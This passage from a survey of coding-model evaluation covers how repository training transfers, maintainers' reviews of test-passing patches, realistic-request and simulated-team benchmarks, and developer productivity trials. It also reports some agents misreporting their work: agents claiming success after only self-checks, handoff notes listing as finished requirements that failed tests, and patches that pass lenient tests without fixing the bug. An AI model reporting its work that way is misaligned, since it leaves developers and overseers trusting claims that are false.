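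Shibaev and colleagues also ran method generation in SWE-agent, the kind of harness the SWE-agent-LM models were trained to use. The agent had to open the file itself and finish within ten steps.

| Model | One reply, no harness | Harness, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

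With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 63.5%, about the same as the untrained model did in a single reply. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that some tasks are better done without an agent, which is surely true of writing one method in a known file.

The table also shows that, inside the harness, the trained models did far better than the untrained ones on a kind of task that their training hadn't included, a benefit the main experiment couldn't detect. The trained models had mostly learned how to work as agents, which doesn't help a model that has to answer in one reply.

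### Training on one Django task at a time

To check that the problem wasn't specific to issue resolution, Shibaev and colleagues ran their own post-training on the two Qwen2.5 models. They trained a separate version of each model on each of the three Django tasks, using 3,180 methods that didn't overlap with the test set. All six versions improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in five.

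After training on repair, the smaller model's repair score rose from 17.8% to 41.0%, while its scores on other tasks each changed by less than three points. After training on completion, its method-generation score fell from 52.9% to 19.8%. Shibaev and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting, meaning that the model had become so used to the completion format that it kept using it on tasks that needed a different one.

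The researchers used standard settings and didn't try to get the best possible result. A more careful recipe might mix in other kinds of task to protect the model's existing abilities. They point out that someone who trained a model this way and tested it only on repair would see a 23-point jump and could easily mistake it for a general improvement.

### Two Qwen models that change places

The starting models also rank differently across benchmarks. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified, 23.0% to 7.0%, and is far ahead on LiveCodeBench. But it scores lower on method completion, 43.5% to 60.2%, a difference of about 60 of the 359 methods. Someone choosing between them for autocomplete by SWE-bench score would have picked the worse one.

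Shibaev and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because it comes from two models. But stronger models also perform unevenly across tasks. In the same tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same on method generation (83.0% and 82.7%) and were 26 points apart on completion (51.3% and 77.4%).

The seven trained models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the models they started from were weak agents by current standards. Shibaev and colleagues say that improvements in leading models, whose makers report results on many kinds of benchmark, are better evidence of general progress. The study's findings therefore apply most directly to small models tuned for one benchmark.

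### Reinforcement learning on project history

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result in *SWE-RL*. The team, mostly from Meta, started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For training, they collected millions of merged GitHub pull requests, leaving out the projects used in SWE-bench, and selected ones that fixed a reported bug.

The model received the bug report along with the full text of the files that needed changing and some that didn't. It reasoned about the problem and wrote its edits in a single reply. Running the tests of so many projects would have been impractical, so the reward was based on how closely the text of the edits matched the developers' patch. An answer in the wrong format scored −1, and any other answer scored between 0 and 1. Makers of coding benchmarks had abandoned this crude kind of text comparison, but it gives partial credit,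 and a version that rewarded only exact matches worked less well.

For comparison, they also trained a copy of the same model on worked examples. They generated these from the same pull requests and mixed in general coding and conversation data to protect the model's other abilities. They then ran all three models on tests unrelated to issue resolution:

| Test | Llama 3.3 | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
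|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (using software libraries), two versions | 28.4 / 29.1 | 25.7 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 29.1 |
| CRUXEval-I (find an input that gives a certain output) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval-O (predict a program's output) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict marking | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient marking | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
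| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Wei and colleagues say the reinforcement-learning model improved in five areas (short functions, library use, reasoning about code, mathematics and general knowledge), while the supervised model got worse on average. The table supports a more modest claim. The reinforcement-learning model's library-use scores didn't change, and its general-knowledge score hardly moved. Its mathematics score rose 10.5 points under strict marking but only 2.8 under lenient marking, because most of the gain under strict marking came from presenting the answer as the instructions asked.

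The supervised model did better than the summary suggests. It lost ground on short functions and library use but gained 8 and 13 points on the two CRUXEval tests. Averaged over the five areas, it lost about 1.3 points with strict marking of the mathematics and gained about 0.7 with lenient marking. The reinforcement learning model still scored higher on every row. This is the cleanest comparison of the two methods because both models started from the same model and learned from the same pull requests.

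The clearest transfer is on CRUXEval, which makes sense because finding a bug also requires following what the code does. None of the tests was a contest-style benchmark, though HumanEval+ comes closest.

### A reward for finishing the job

Mehta and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters. They work at Surge AI, which sells the kind of training data they tested and so has a commercial interest in a good result. Their training set had 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of these, the model had to make a requested change to an existing project, and in the other 700 it had to produce a specific result on the command line.

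Each task lists its requirements one by one, and hidden checks test each of them. The reward has two parts:

R = 0 if any pass-to-pass test fails; otherwise R = (checks passed) / (all checks of the requested work)

Suppose a task has 12 checks for the requested feature and 100 pass-to-pass tests of existing behaviour. An attempt that passes 3 of the 12 checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but fails one pass-to-pass test scores 0. The model therefore can't make up for breaking old features by adding new ones. The command-line tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so their reward is the share of checks passed.

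Partial credit matters most on hard tasks, where every attempt may fall short. If two of eight attempts at the 12-check task pass nine checks and the other six pass three, an all-or-nothing reward would be 0 for all eight, and the model would learn nothing from them. With partial credit, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. The two better attempts get an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, the same as if two attempts had succeeded outright and six had failed.

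After one pass through the tasks, the model scored higher on all six outside benchmarks that the researchers ran:

| Benchmark | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
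| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, so those gains, taken alone, could be due to chance. On SWE-Marathon, the model solved four more tasks out of 20. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the two don't count as separate evidence. When the results are pooled over the five independent sets of tasks, though, a gain this consistent would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon, and Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 came out after Surge had collected its training data. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, the model worked in harnesses it had never trained in.

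Mehta and colleagues then read pairs of attempts at the same task to see what had changed. One task, in the web framework FastAPI, had 20 requirements. The original model built nearly the whole feature but violated requirement 18 by putting two functions in the wrong place. It passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the task. The trained model put the functions where the specification required and passed all 137. The researchers conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge about software.

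I expect some of that is true, but the examples can't establish it because they all come from tasks that the original model failed and the trained one passed. The tasks that the original model passed and the trained one failed might make the training look less helpful. The drop in the typical number of steps on DeepSWE, from 150 to 98, is stronger evidence because it covers all 113 tasks.

*CodeMidas* (2026) reports a similar experiment with tasks derived from source code. Reinforcement learning raised scores on all five outside benchmarks, including DeepSWE (from 10.0% to 21.7%) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (from 63.7% to 72.2%). This makes Surge's result less likely to depend on something special about its own tasks. But every benchmark Mehta and colleagues ran has an agent working on a project or a command line, so they did not test whether the model also got better at contest problems.

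### Building programs from scratch

Training on worked examples can also carry over to other coding abilities. In *MindForge*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, to rebuild command-line programs without seeing their source code, as ProgramBench requires. They trained it on 973 recordings of a stronger model, GLM-5.2, doing the same task on 562 programs, none of them from the benchmark.

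On ProgramBench, the share of tests passed rose from 38.0% to 49.5%. The model also improved on seven benchmarks of other kinds:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoZero-C2Rust | Translate C programs into Rust | 47.0% | 78.0% |
| NL2Repo-Bench, no tests supplied | Write a whole project from a description | 18.9% | 23.5% |
| DeepSWE | Add a feature | 1.8% | 15.9% |
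| FeatBench | Add a feature | 50.1% | 55.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve an issue | 68.8% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make a larger change | 45.4% | 51.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Resolve an issue in other languages | 62.6% | 67.8% |

The gains on the issue-resolution benchmarks are especially interesting because the training contained no issues and no existing code to repair. However, in about 60% of the training recordings, GLM-5.2 found and fixed a bug in its own code.

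Some of the improvement comes from working longer. On ProgramBench, the trained model used an average of 58 million tokens per program, up from 10 million, and made more than twice as many tool calls. A smaller share of its commands failed, and it changed its code more often after a failure, so it wasn't just repeating itself. But a company would have to pay for the extra tokens, and the scores don't show how well the original model would have done if it had a similar budget and were pushed to keep going. This evaluation also didn't include a contest-style benchmark.

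### Why the results disagree

*SWE-RL* suggests that differences in training method explain the disagreement. In reinforcement learning a model improves on its own answers, whereas worked examples push it to copy someone else's, including their format. This fits DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone and was the only one of the seven models in the Django study with more gains than losses. But *MindForge* used only worked examples and reported gains everywhere. And when NVIDIA trained its small Nemotron-Cascade models on repository tasks by reinforcement learning, their LiveCodeBench scores didn't change. The training method probably affects how much a model forgets, but it can't explain all of the disagreement.

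Training on worked examples also helped in *daVinci-Env* (2026), but this result needs more caution. Researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on recordings of agents resolving issues, and the models' scores on short programming problems, mathematics and science all rose. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 61.4% to 90.5% on HumanEval. Both started as base models with no post-training, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer a request properly. The models in the Django study had mostly learned that already and had less to gain.

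Model size may affect whether training on repository tasks improves other coding abilities, but the ability a model starts with may matter more. SWE-agent-LM-7B and SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from the same collection of tasks. The smaller model did very badly when it had to answer without a harness, while the larger one kept its old format and improved slightly at method generation. Above some size, a model can apparently learn a new way of working without losing the old one. But the *MindForge* model is smaller than most of those in the Django study, so size alone may not explain the results. Before its extra training, Qwen3.6-27B already resolved 69% of SWE-bench Verified, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B resolved 7%. A model that can barely operate a harness spends much of its training learning to do so, while one that already can is able to learn other skills.

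There is better evidence about the breadth of the training data, because two teams varied it directly. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, had AI agents invent whole software projects and used them to create a mixture of tasks: building features, resolving issues, writing tests that reproduce a bug, and writing a library from scratch. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, left out issue resolution entirely. Their tasks included finding the function that matches a description, finding the code that an issue is about, and rewriting a function whose body was missing. Xie and colleagues compared both with training on issue resolution alone, all starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

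| Training data | Resolving issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests that reproduce a bug (SWT-Bench Verified) | Writing a library (Commit-0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| R2E-Gym, issues only | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith, issues only | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues' mixture | 31.2% | 16.2% | 14.0% |
| Hybrid-Gym, no issue resolution | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |

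Two of the seven models in the Django study were trained only on issue resolution. After that training, one of them scored half as high at writing tests, which seems odd given that its bug-fixing score had risen fivefold. Broader training produced more balanced results, but scores on issue resolution were a few points lower.

Training on a broader mix of tasks can also improve issue resolution. Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller model on 213 issue-resolution examples, and it resolved 11.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding 280 examples of general feature building left the score at 11.0%, but adding the test-writing and library examples as well raised it to 17.0%. That last step also increased the amount of data by over 40%, so the gain may not come entirely from variety.

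How much training helps on a test depends most on whether the two require a similar way of working, rather than whether they cover the same subject. Shibaev and colleagues chose Django because the trained models should be familiar with it. But Xie and colleagues found that training on examples from the 12 SWE-bench projects helped no more on SWE-bench than training on other projects did. When they removed the step in which the agent edits a file, most of the benefit disappeared, even though the model still had to search the project and say what should change. Models seem to carry over mostly the routine of searching, editing and checking.

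Training may carry over mainly to tests that use the same format, which would explain most of the results. The *MindForge* and Surge models were trained and tested as agents. The SWE-RL model was trained to reason and then answer in a single reply, and its tests in mathematics and short functions used that format too. The models in the Django study were trained as agents but had to answer in a single reply in every test except one, where they could use a harness and easily beat the untrained models. No team has tested this explanation by giving one trained model both kinds of test on the same large set of tasks, so it remains a guess.

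Contest problems are far from repository tasks by this measure, since a model solves them in one reply and has no project to search. The available results are consistent with that. Five of the seven models in the Django study got slightly or clearly worse on LiveCodeBench, and the Nemotron-Cascade models did not change. The distance seems similar in the other direction, because Xie and colleagues found that training on LiveCodeBench problems did little for issue resolution even after they put each problem inside a dummy repository. All of these models are small, though. Running LiveCodeBench Pro on Kimi K2.7 Code before and after Surge's training would show whether a much larger model behaves differently, and it would cost very little compared with the training.

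## Whether a repository score predicts work that developers accept

Training can raise a model's repository scores by ten points or more, but a company using the model needs to know how much of the model's work its developers will keep. A benchmark only checks whether a patch passes tests, but in a real project a maintainer also reads the patch and may send it back.

### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

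In March 2026, METR published the most direct check of whether repository scores predict work that developers accept. It hired four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The patches came from runs by Epoch AI and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and most had passed its tests.

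METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or asked for changes and gave the main reason. They also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how close it was to something they would merge. The project's usual automatic checks couldn't run on the old code, so METR told the reviewers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which a maintainer would normally demand, so the review was easier on the models than a real one.

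The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches that the projects had already merged, but accepted only 68% of them. On average, they judged the gold patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of the disagreement was probably about details.

A review that turns away a third of known good work would make any model look bad, so METR divided by the human rate:

adjusted rate = (share of tasks with an accepted patch) / 0.68

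If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. The test score needs no adjustment because every gold patch passes the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 points below the test score after the adjustment and about 35 points below it without the adjustment. METR summarizes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

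The size of the gap depends on the 68% human acceptance rate, which is based on only 47 patches. Chance alone could put the true rate as low as about 55% or as high as 81%, which would put the model in the example at 62% or 42%, respectively. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The reviewers may also have recognised some gold patches, since that code is now part of their projects. If so, the human rate is too high and the models' adjusted rates are too low.

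METR's other assumption, that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests, is better supported. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a patch for only one task.

Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs, broke other code, or worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, though many more of its attempts failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

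A team can address bad style, for example by giving the model clearer instructions. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the problem is worse, because the tests were too lenient to catch it. Audits of these benchmarks have also found this fault.

METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that a model completes half the time:

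| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

METR trusts this table only as evidence that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon. Most tasks in the benchmark take less than an hour, so there is little data for fitting the curves behind these numbers. Still, the table is one of the few ways to check whether a repository score ranks models as maintainers would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads both columns, but GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. The rank correlation is about 0.5, though five models are too few to show how closely the two rankings agree in general.

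METR found weaker evidence that the gap is widening. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the margin of error is large enough that this could be chance. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year with an even larger margin of error, and on scikit-learn the acceptance rate rose faster than test scores.

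METR doesn't conclude that models can't produce mergeable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors revise their work after reading the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style complaints. The study covers models only up to late 2025. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified have since passed 95%, and the gap for current models could be smaller or larger than 24 points.

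### Requests as developers write them

SWE-bench tasks begin with an issue written so that strangers could act on it. Developers who use a coding agent type something much shorter. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *RealSWE*. They took the first message from each of 5,851 recorded sessions of developers using coding agents. They kept requests to write or debug code and removed text that a tool or another model had generated. They compared the remaining 718 requests with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

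In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and nothing else, or added only some loose detail such as a link. The same was true of 7% of the benchmark tasks. These are the shares that included each kind of further information:

| Information in the request | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: what the program should do instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
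| Bug fixes: software versions and other details of the environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Feature requests: why the user wants the feature | 8.9% | 96.1% |

To test how this affects scores, Kim and colleagues took 381 benchmark tasks whose descriptions contained every kind of information, adding the environment details to some of them. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences by kind of information and rewrote them in the casual style of real requests. The researchers then removed information to match what developers typically provide. One Sphinx task shrank to a request to fix an error about duplicate glossary terms, with the warning message pasted in. The researchers did not change the code, the gold patch or the hidden tests.

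Seven models attempted both versions in mini-SWE-agent, three times each. All seven scored lower on the realistic requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The drops ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which went from 53.9% to 45.9%. Scores dropped more on bug fixes (9.1 points) than on feature requests (3.7).

Four of the models then attempted versions of the tasks with one kind of information removed at a time. Casual wording alone made no consistent difference. For bug fixes, removing the steps to reproduce, the environment and other extra details lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, and removing the description of the correct behaviour lowered them by another 8.0. For feature requests, removing the reason for the request lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was clear for only one of the four models. The most useful thing a developer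 can add to a bug report is therefore a sentence about the correct behaviour, but only one in twenty does this.

The order of the models also changed a little. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second and overtook Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task.

The 6.4-point drop may not be a good estimate of what users lose. The hidden tests still check details that the shortened request leaves out, so a model can fail even when it builds something the user would have been happy with. A model in a real session can also ask what the user wants, which it couldn't do here. Kim and colleagues add that they didn't test the strongest models, which may be better at guessing what a vague request means.

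Real sessions also contain work that no issue describes. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Titov, 2026) studied 4,782 sessions from JetBrains' programming tools. A third of them had at least three messages from the user, and in these, people switched between asking questions about the code, planning, reviewing, reorganising code and running things. The mix of activities differed markedly across three public collections of sessions, so no single benchmark could be realistic for everyone. When Titov's team gave a model each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in several steps instead of all at once, the cost roughly doubled and the share of tasks solved didn't change consistently.

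### Whole assignments in a simulated company

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the agent has to find out what to build before building it, as employees often do. It has 101 assignments in 101 real projects, covering 11 programming languages. The agent joins a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, each with only part of the information. It starts with a brief handoff note and has to collect the requirements from the colleagues and from workplace records, some of which contradict each other. Private tests then check the code it delivers.

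In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the two best of the eleven models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments, Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, and no other model completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and learned about 2% of the requirements they held. A version of the same model has resolved 96.4% of SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks don't require asking anyone for information.

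Missing information explains less of the failure than one might expect. When the researchers gave the models GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the full requirements at the start, the share of tests each passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither completed any more assignments.

Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a work item to the person responsible for it, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. According to Cornelißen, it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Among the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed even though the model had the requirement. Of the 826 requirements that its handoff notes reported as finished, 255 (31%) failed their tests.

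The completion rate is low partly because the assignments are large. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines in 60 files on average, about 28 times the size of the average SWE-Bench Pro patch, and the agent has eight hours. A single failed test makes the whole assignment count as incomplete, while a human team would send the work back for another round. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the colleagues, and real colleagues might volunteer more information or answer fewer questions. The result is therefore better evidence of how agents fail on long assignments than of the share of a company's work they could do.

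*Multi-step SWE* (2026) supports the same conclusion without simulated colleagues. In each of its 69 tasks, an agent works on one codebase over 5 to 15 steps, each building on the agent's earlier code. Models often passed single steps but rarely completed whole tasks. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

### Private code and stricter graders

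Private code avoids most of the risk of leaked answers. But most of the available results come from companies that sell evaluations or data, and these companies benefit if readers conclude that public benchmarks aren't enough.

Deng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% of SWE-Bench Pro's 276 private tasks and 22.7% of its public tasks. GPT-5 solved 14.9% of the private tasks and 23.1% of the public ones. The paper gives GPT-5 a higher public score, 25.9%, which would make its drop larger. With 276 private tasks, Claude's drop could be chance, but GPT-5's is probably real. Both models are from 2025, and the comparison can't show whether they did worse because the private code was unfamiliar or because the tasks were harder.

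Specific Labs licenses private code from companies and used it to build Real-SWE, which is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' RealSWE. In one task, the agent has to repair a billing service that has stopped charging tax. Each business on the platform handles tax differently, and some customers are exempt. If the tax authority's system rejects an address, the program must report the error and still issue the invoice.

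The benchmark has only ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each task eight times with each of eight pairings of model and harness, for a total of 640 runs. The top score, 38.8% from Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, amounts to 31 of its 80 runs. Repeating the runs makes the score on these ten tasks more precise, but it reveals little about how a model would do on other tasks. If a model went from always solving one task to never solving it, its score would fall by ten points, which is more than the gap between first and third place.

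GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 each resolved more than 95% of SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests, but on Real-SWE they scored 16.2% and 23.8%, with GPT-5.6 Sol in last place. Private code is one possible reason for the gap, but the harnesses and the kind of work also differ. Whatever the cause, a buyer who relied on the Verified scores would have greatly overestimated how well these models handle billing repairs.

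Two newer benchmarks are designed to grade work as a demanding colleague would. For *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), senior engineers wrote 60 tasks, mostly in private production code. Each task has a hidden list of about 21 criteria on average, such as noticing a risk the request never mentioned, reusing existing code and reporting honestly what the agent did and didn't check. One unsupported claim can fail an otherwise strong attempt. A language model does the grading. Each of three candidate graders agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of the criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other.

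The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra was one of three models that passed 31–34%, and 13 models passed at most 18.9%. The engineers built each task around a point where a leading model had failed, so the scores are low by design and don't measure how often a model's everyday work is acceptable.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 tasks that experienced engineers wrote for codebases they know. A solution earns partial credit for what works, has its score capped if it lacks something essential, and gets zero if it should never be merged. The scores of seven leading models spanned 35 points, and no task was solved by all of them. The top two tied but succeeded on different tasks. The team still plans to have an independent judge check a sample of the grades, so nobody yet knows how closely the scores match real maintainers' decisions.

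### Timing developers at work

Another approach is to measure whether AI helps people get their own work done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in well-known projects they regularly contribute to. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't choose easier ones for the AI.

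The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, and afterwards they still overestimated how much it had helped. The best models of the time could resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so reading that score as a share of real work would have led someone to expect a large speedup. METR later said that its maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. This seems reasonable because a developer who has to repair or discard many plausible patches can lose more time than the good ones save. But the trial covers only a few people who knew their projects extremely well and used tools that are now old, so it doesn't show how AI affects developers today.

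METR tried to update its earlier trial from August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the new data. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They probably gain the most from it, so a trial without them is likely to underestimate the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't measure time reliably when a developer ran several agents at once.

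METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so no one had to work without AI. All participants spent eight hours speeding up the same model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model is more useful for that task. However, the pilot used only one task, which had a clear numerical goal, and nobody had to accept or maintain the result.

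*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on 300 million work events at 718 companies to compare earlier and later adopters of AI tools. Both coding assistants and agents increased coding productivity, but the companies' software output didn't rise to match. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These results from ordinary companies agree with what METR's maintainers found. However, adoption wasn't random, and the data can't separate the effect of badly written AI code from the effect of having more code to review.

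### Porting Bun in 11 days

In 2026, one developer used Claude, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, to translate Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and many of its bugs came from memory mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes of this kind. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that a small team would have needed a full year for the port.

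Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and saved the result as a guide. After a trial on three files, 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448. Early on, some copies ran version-control commands that interfered with the others' work, so Sumner forbade those commands. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days. None of the code compiled at that point, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. It then worked until the tests passed.

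The main check on correctness was Bun's own test suite, which makes about a million assertions about what the program should do. The suite is in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one. Willison calls it a crucial factor because it could serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program has to pass.

Besides using tests, Sumner had two further copies of Claude review each change before it went in. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume that it was wrong. In one case they noticed that new code, which compiled and looked plausible, freed memory that another part of the program was still going to use. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output, and when he found a problem, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

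Few programming jobs come with such a good way to check the result. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so no one had to gather requirements, and Sumner asked for a close translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible. Li, Jin and colleagues found that agents benefit most from tests that reproduce the problem, and Bun's agents had an enormous number of them. A company that has a thorough test suite and wants the same program in another language has reason to be encouraged by the port. The port is much weaker evidence that agents can add a feature nobody has specified.

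Sumner discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. His account describes one success that he led, and failed attempts are less likely to be written up. But he is also the maintainer, and he decided to merge the result into a program with more than 22 million downloads a month, which is a much more serious form of acceptance than passing a benchmark.

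### What contest scores predict about real work

No published study seems to compare models' contest scores with how often developers accept their work. METR's review used patches from SWE-bench Verified, and its developer trials measured time. Chi and colleagues built EDIT-Bench from developers' own requests but did not compare it with a contest-style benchmark.

GPT-5 had a far higher Codeforces rating than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR's maintainers preferred Claude's patches. GPT-5 did worse mainly on code quality, which contests don't grade. This fits the idea that contest skill doesn't help much with the problems maintainers complain about. But it is only one pair of models, and the two companies trained them differently in many other ways.

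A proper test would need perhaps 20 models with a wide range of contest scores, and maintainers who review their patches without knowing which model wrote them. METR's reviewers looked at 296 patches for five models, so 20 models would require about 1,200 patches. Reviewing them would take a lot of maintainers' time, which is probably why nobody has run such a test.

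## How to choose an evaluation for a particular decision

Nobody has measured how well most coding scores predict work that developers accept, so a team choosing a model has to judge how closely a test resembles its own work. The team can choose and run an evaluation in six steps: name the work, pick tests that resemble it, use the same harness and budget for every model, check how recent the tasks are, run enough tasks, and read some of the outputs. Public scores are often enough to rule out weak candidates, but a small test built from the team's own past changes is usually better for choosing between the last two or three.

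### Name the work and match the test to it

"Coding" is too broad to test. A useful description of the work covers the programming language, the size of a typical change, how much detail the requests contain, and who checks the result. For example, "fixing bugs in a Java billing service from two-sentence tickets, with one reviewer" is narrow enough to rule out most benchmarks.

| Work | Closest public tests | Main weakness |
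|---|---|---|
| Completing lines in an editor | CrossCodeEval, RepoBench | Correct lines can lose marks for differing from the original text |
| Small edits to one file | EDIT-Bench | Only 109 distinct problems |
| Fixing reported bugs | SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-rebench | No check of code quality |
| Adding features | DeepSWE | No check of code quality |
| Changes that a maintainer will review | FrontierCode | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks |
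| Self-contained algorithms | LiveCodeBench Pro, OJBench | No existing code |

For a narrow job, one closely matched benchmark is better than several loosely matched ones. A team that uses the same model for many kinds of work needs several benchmarks, because a model can lead on one and trail on another. A bad match usually shows up when the team compares the model's failures on the benchmark with its failures at work. If the model fails the benchmark on rare inputs but reviewers at work complain that it duplicates existing functions, the benchmark isn't testing for the problem the team has.

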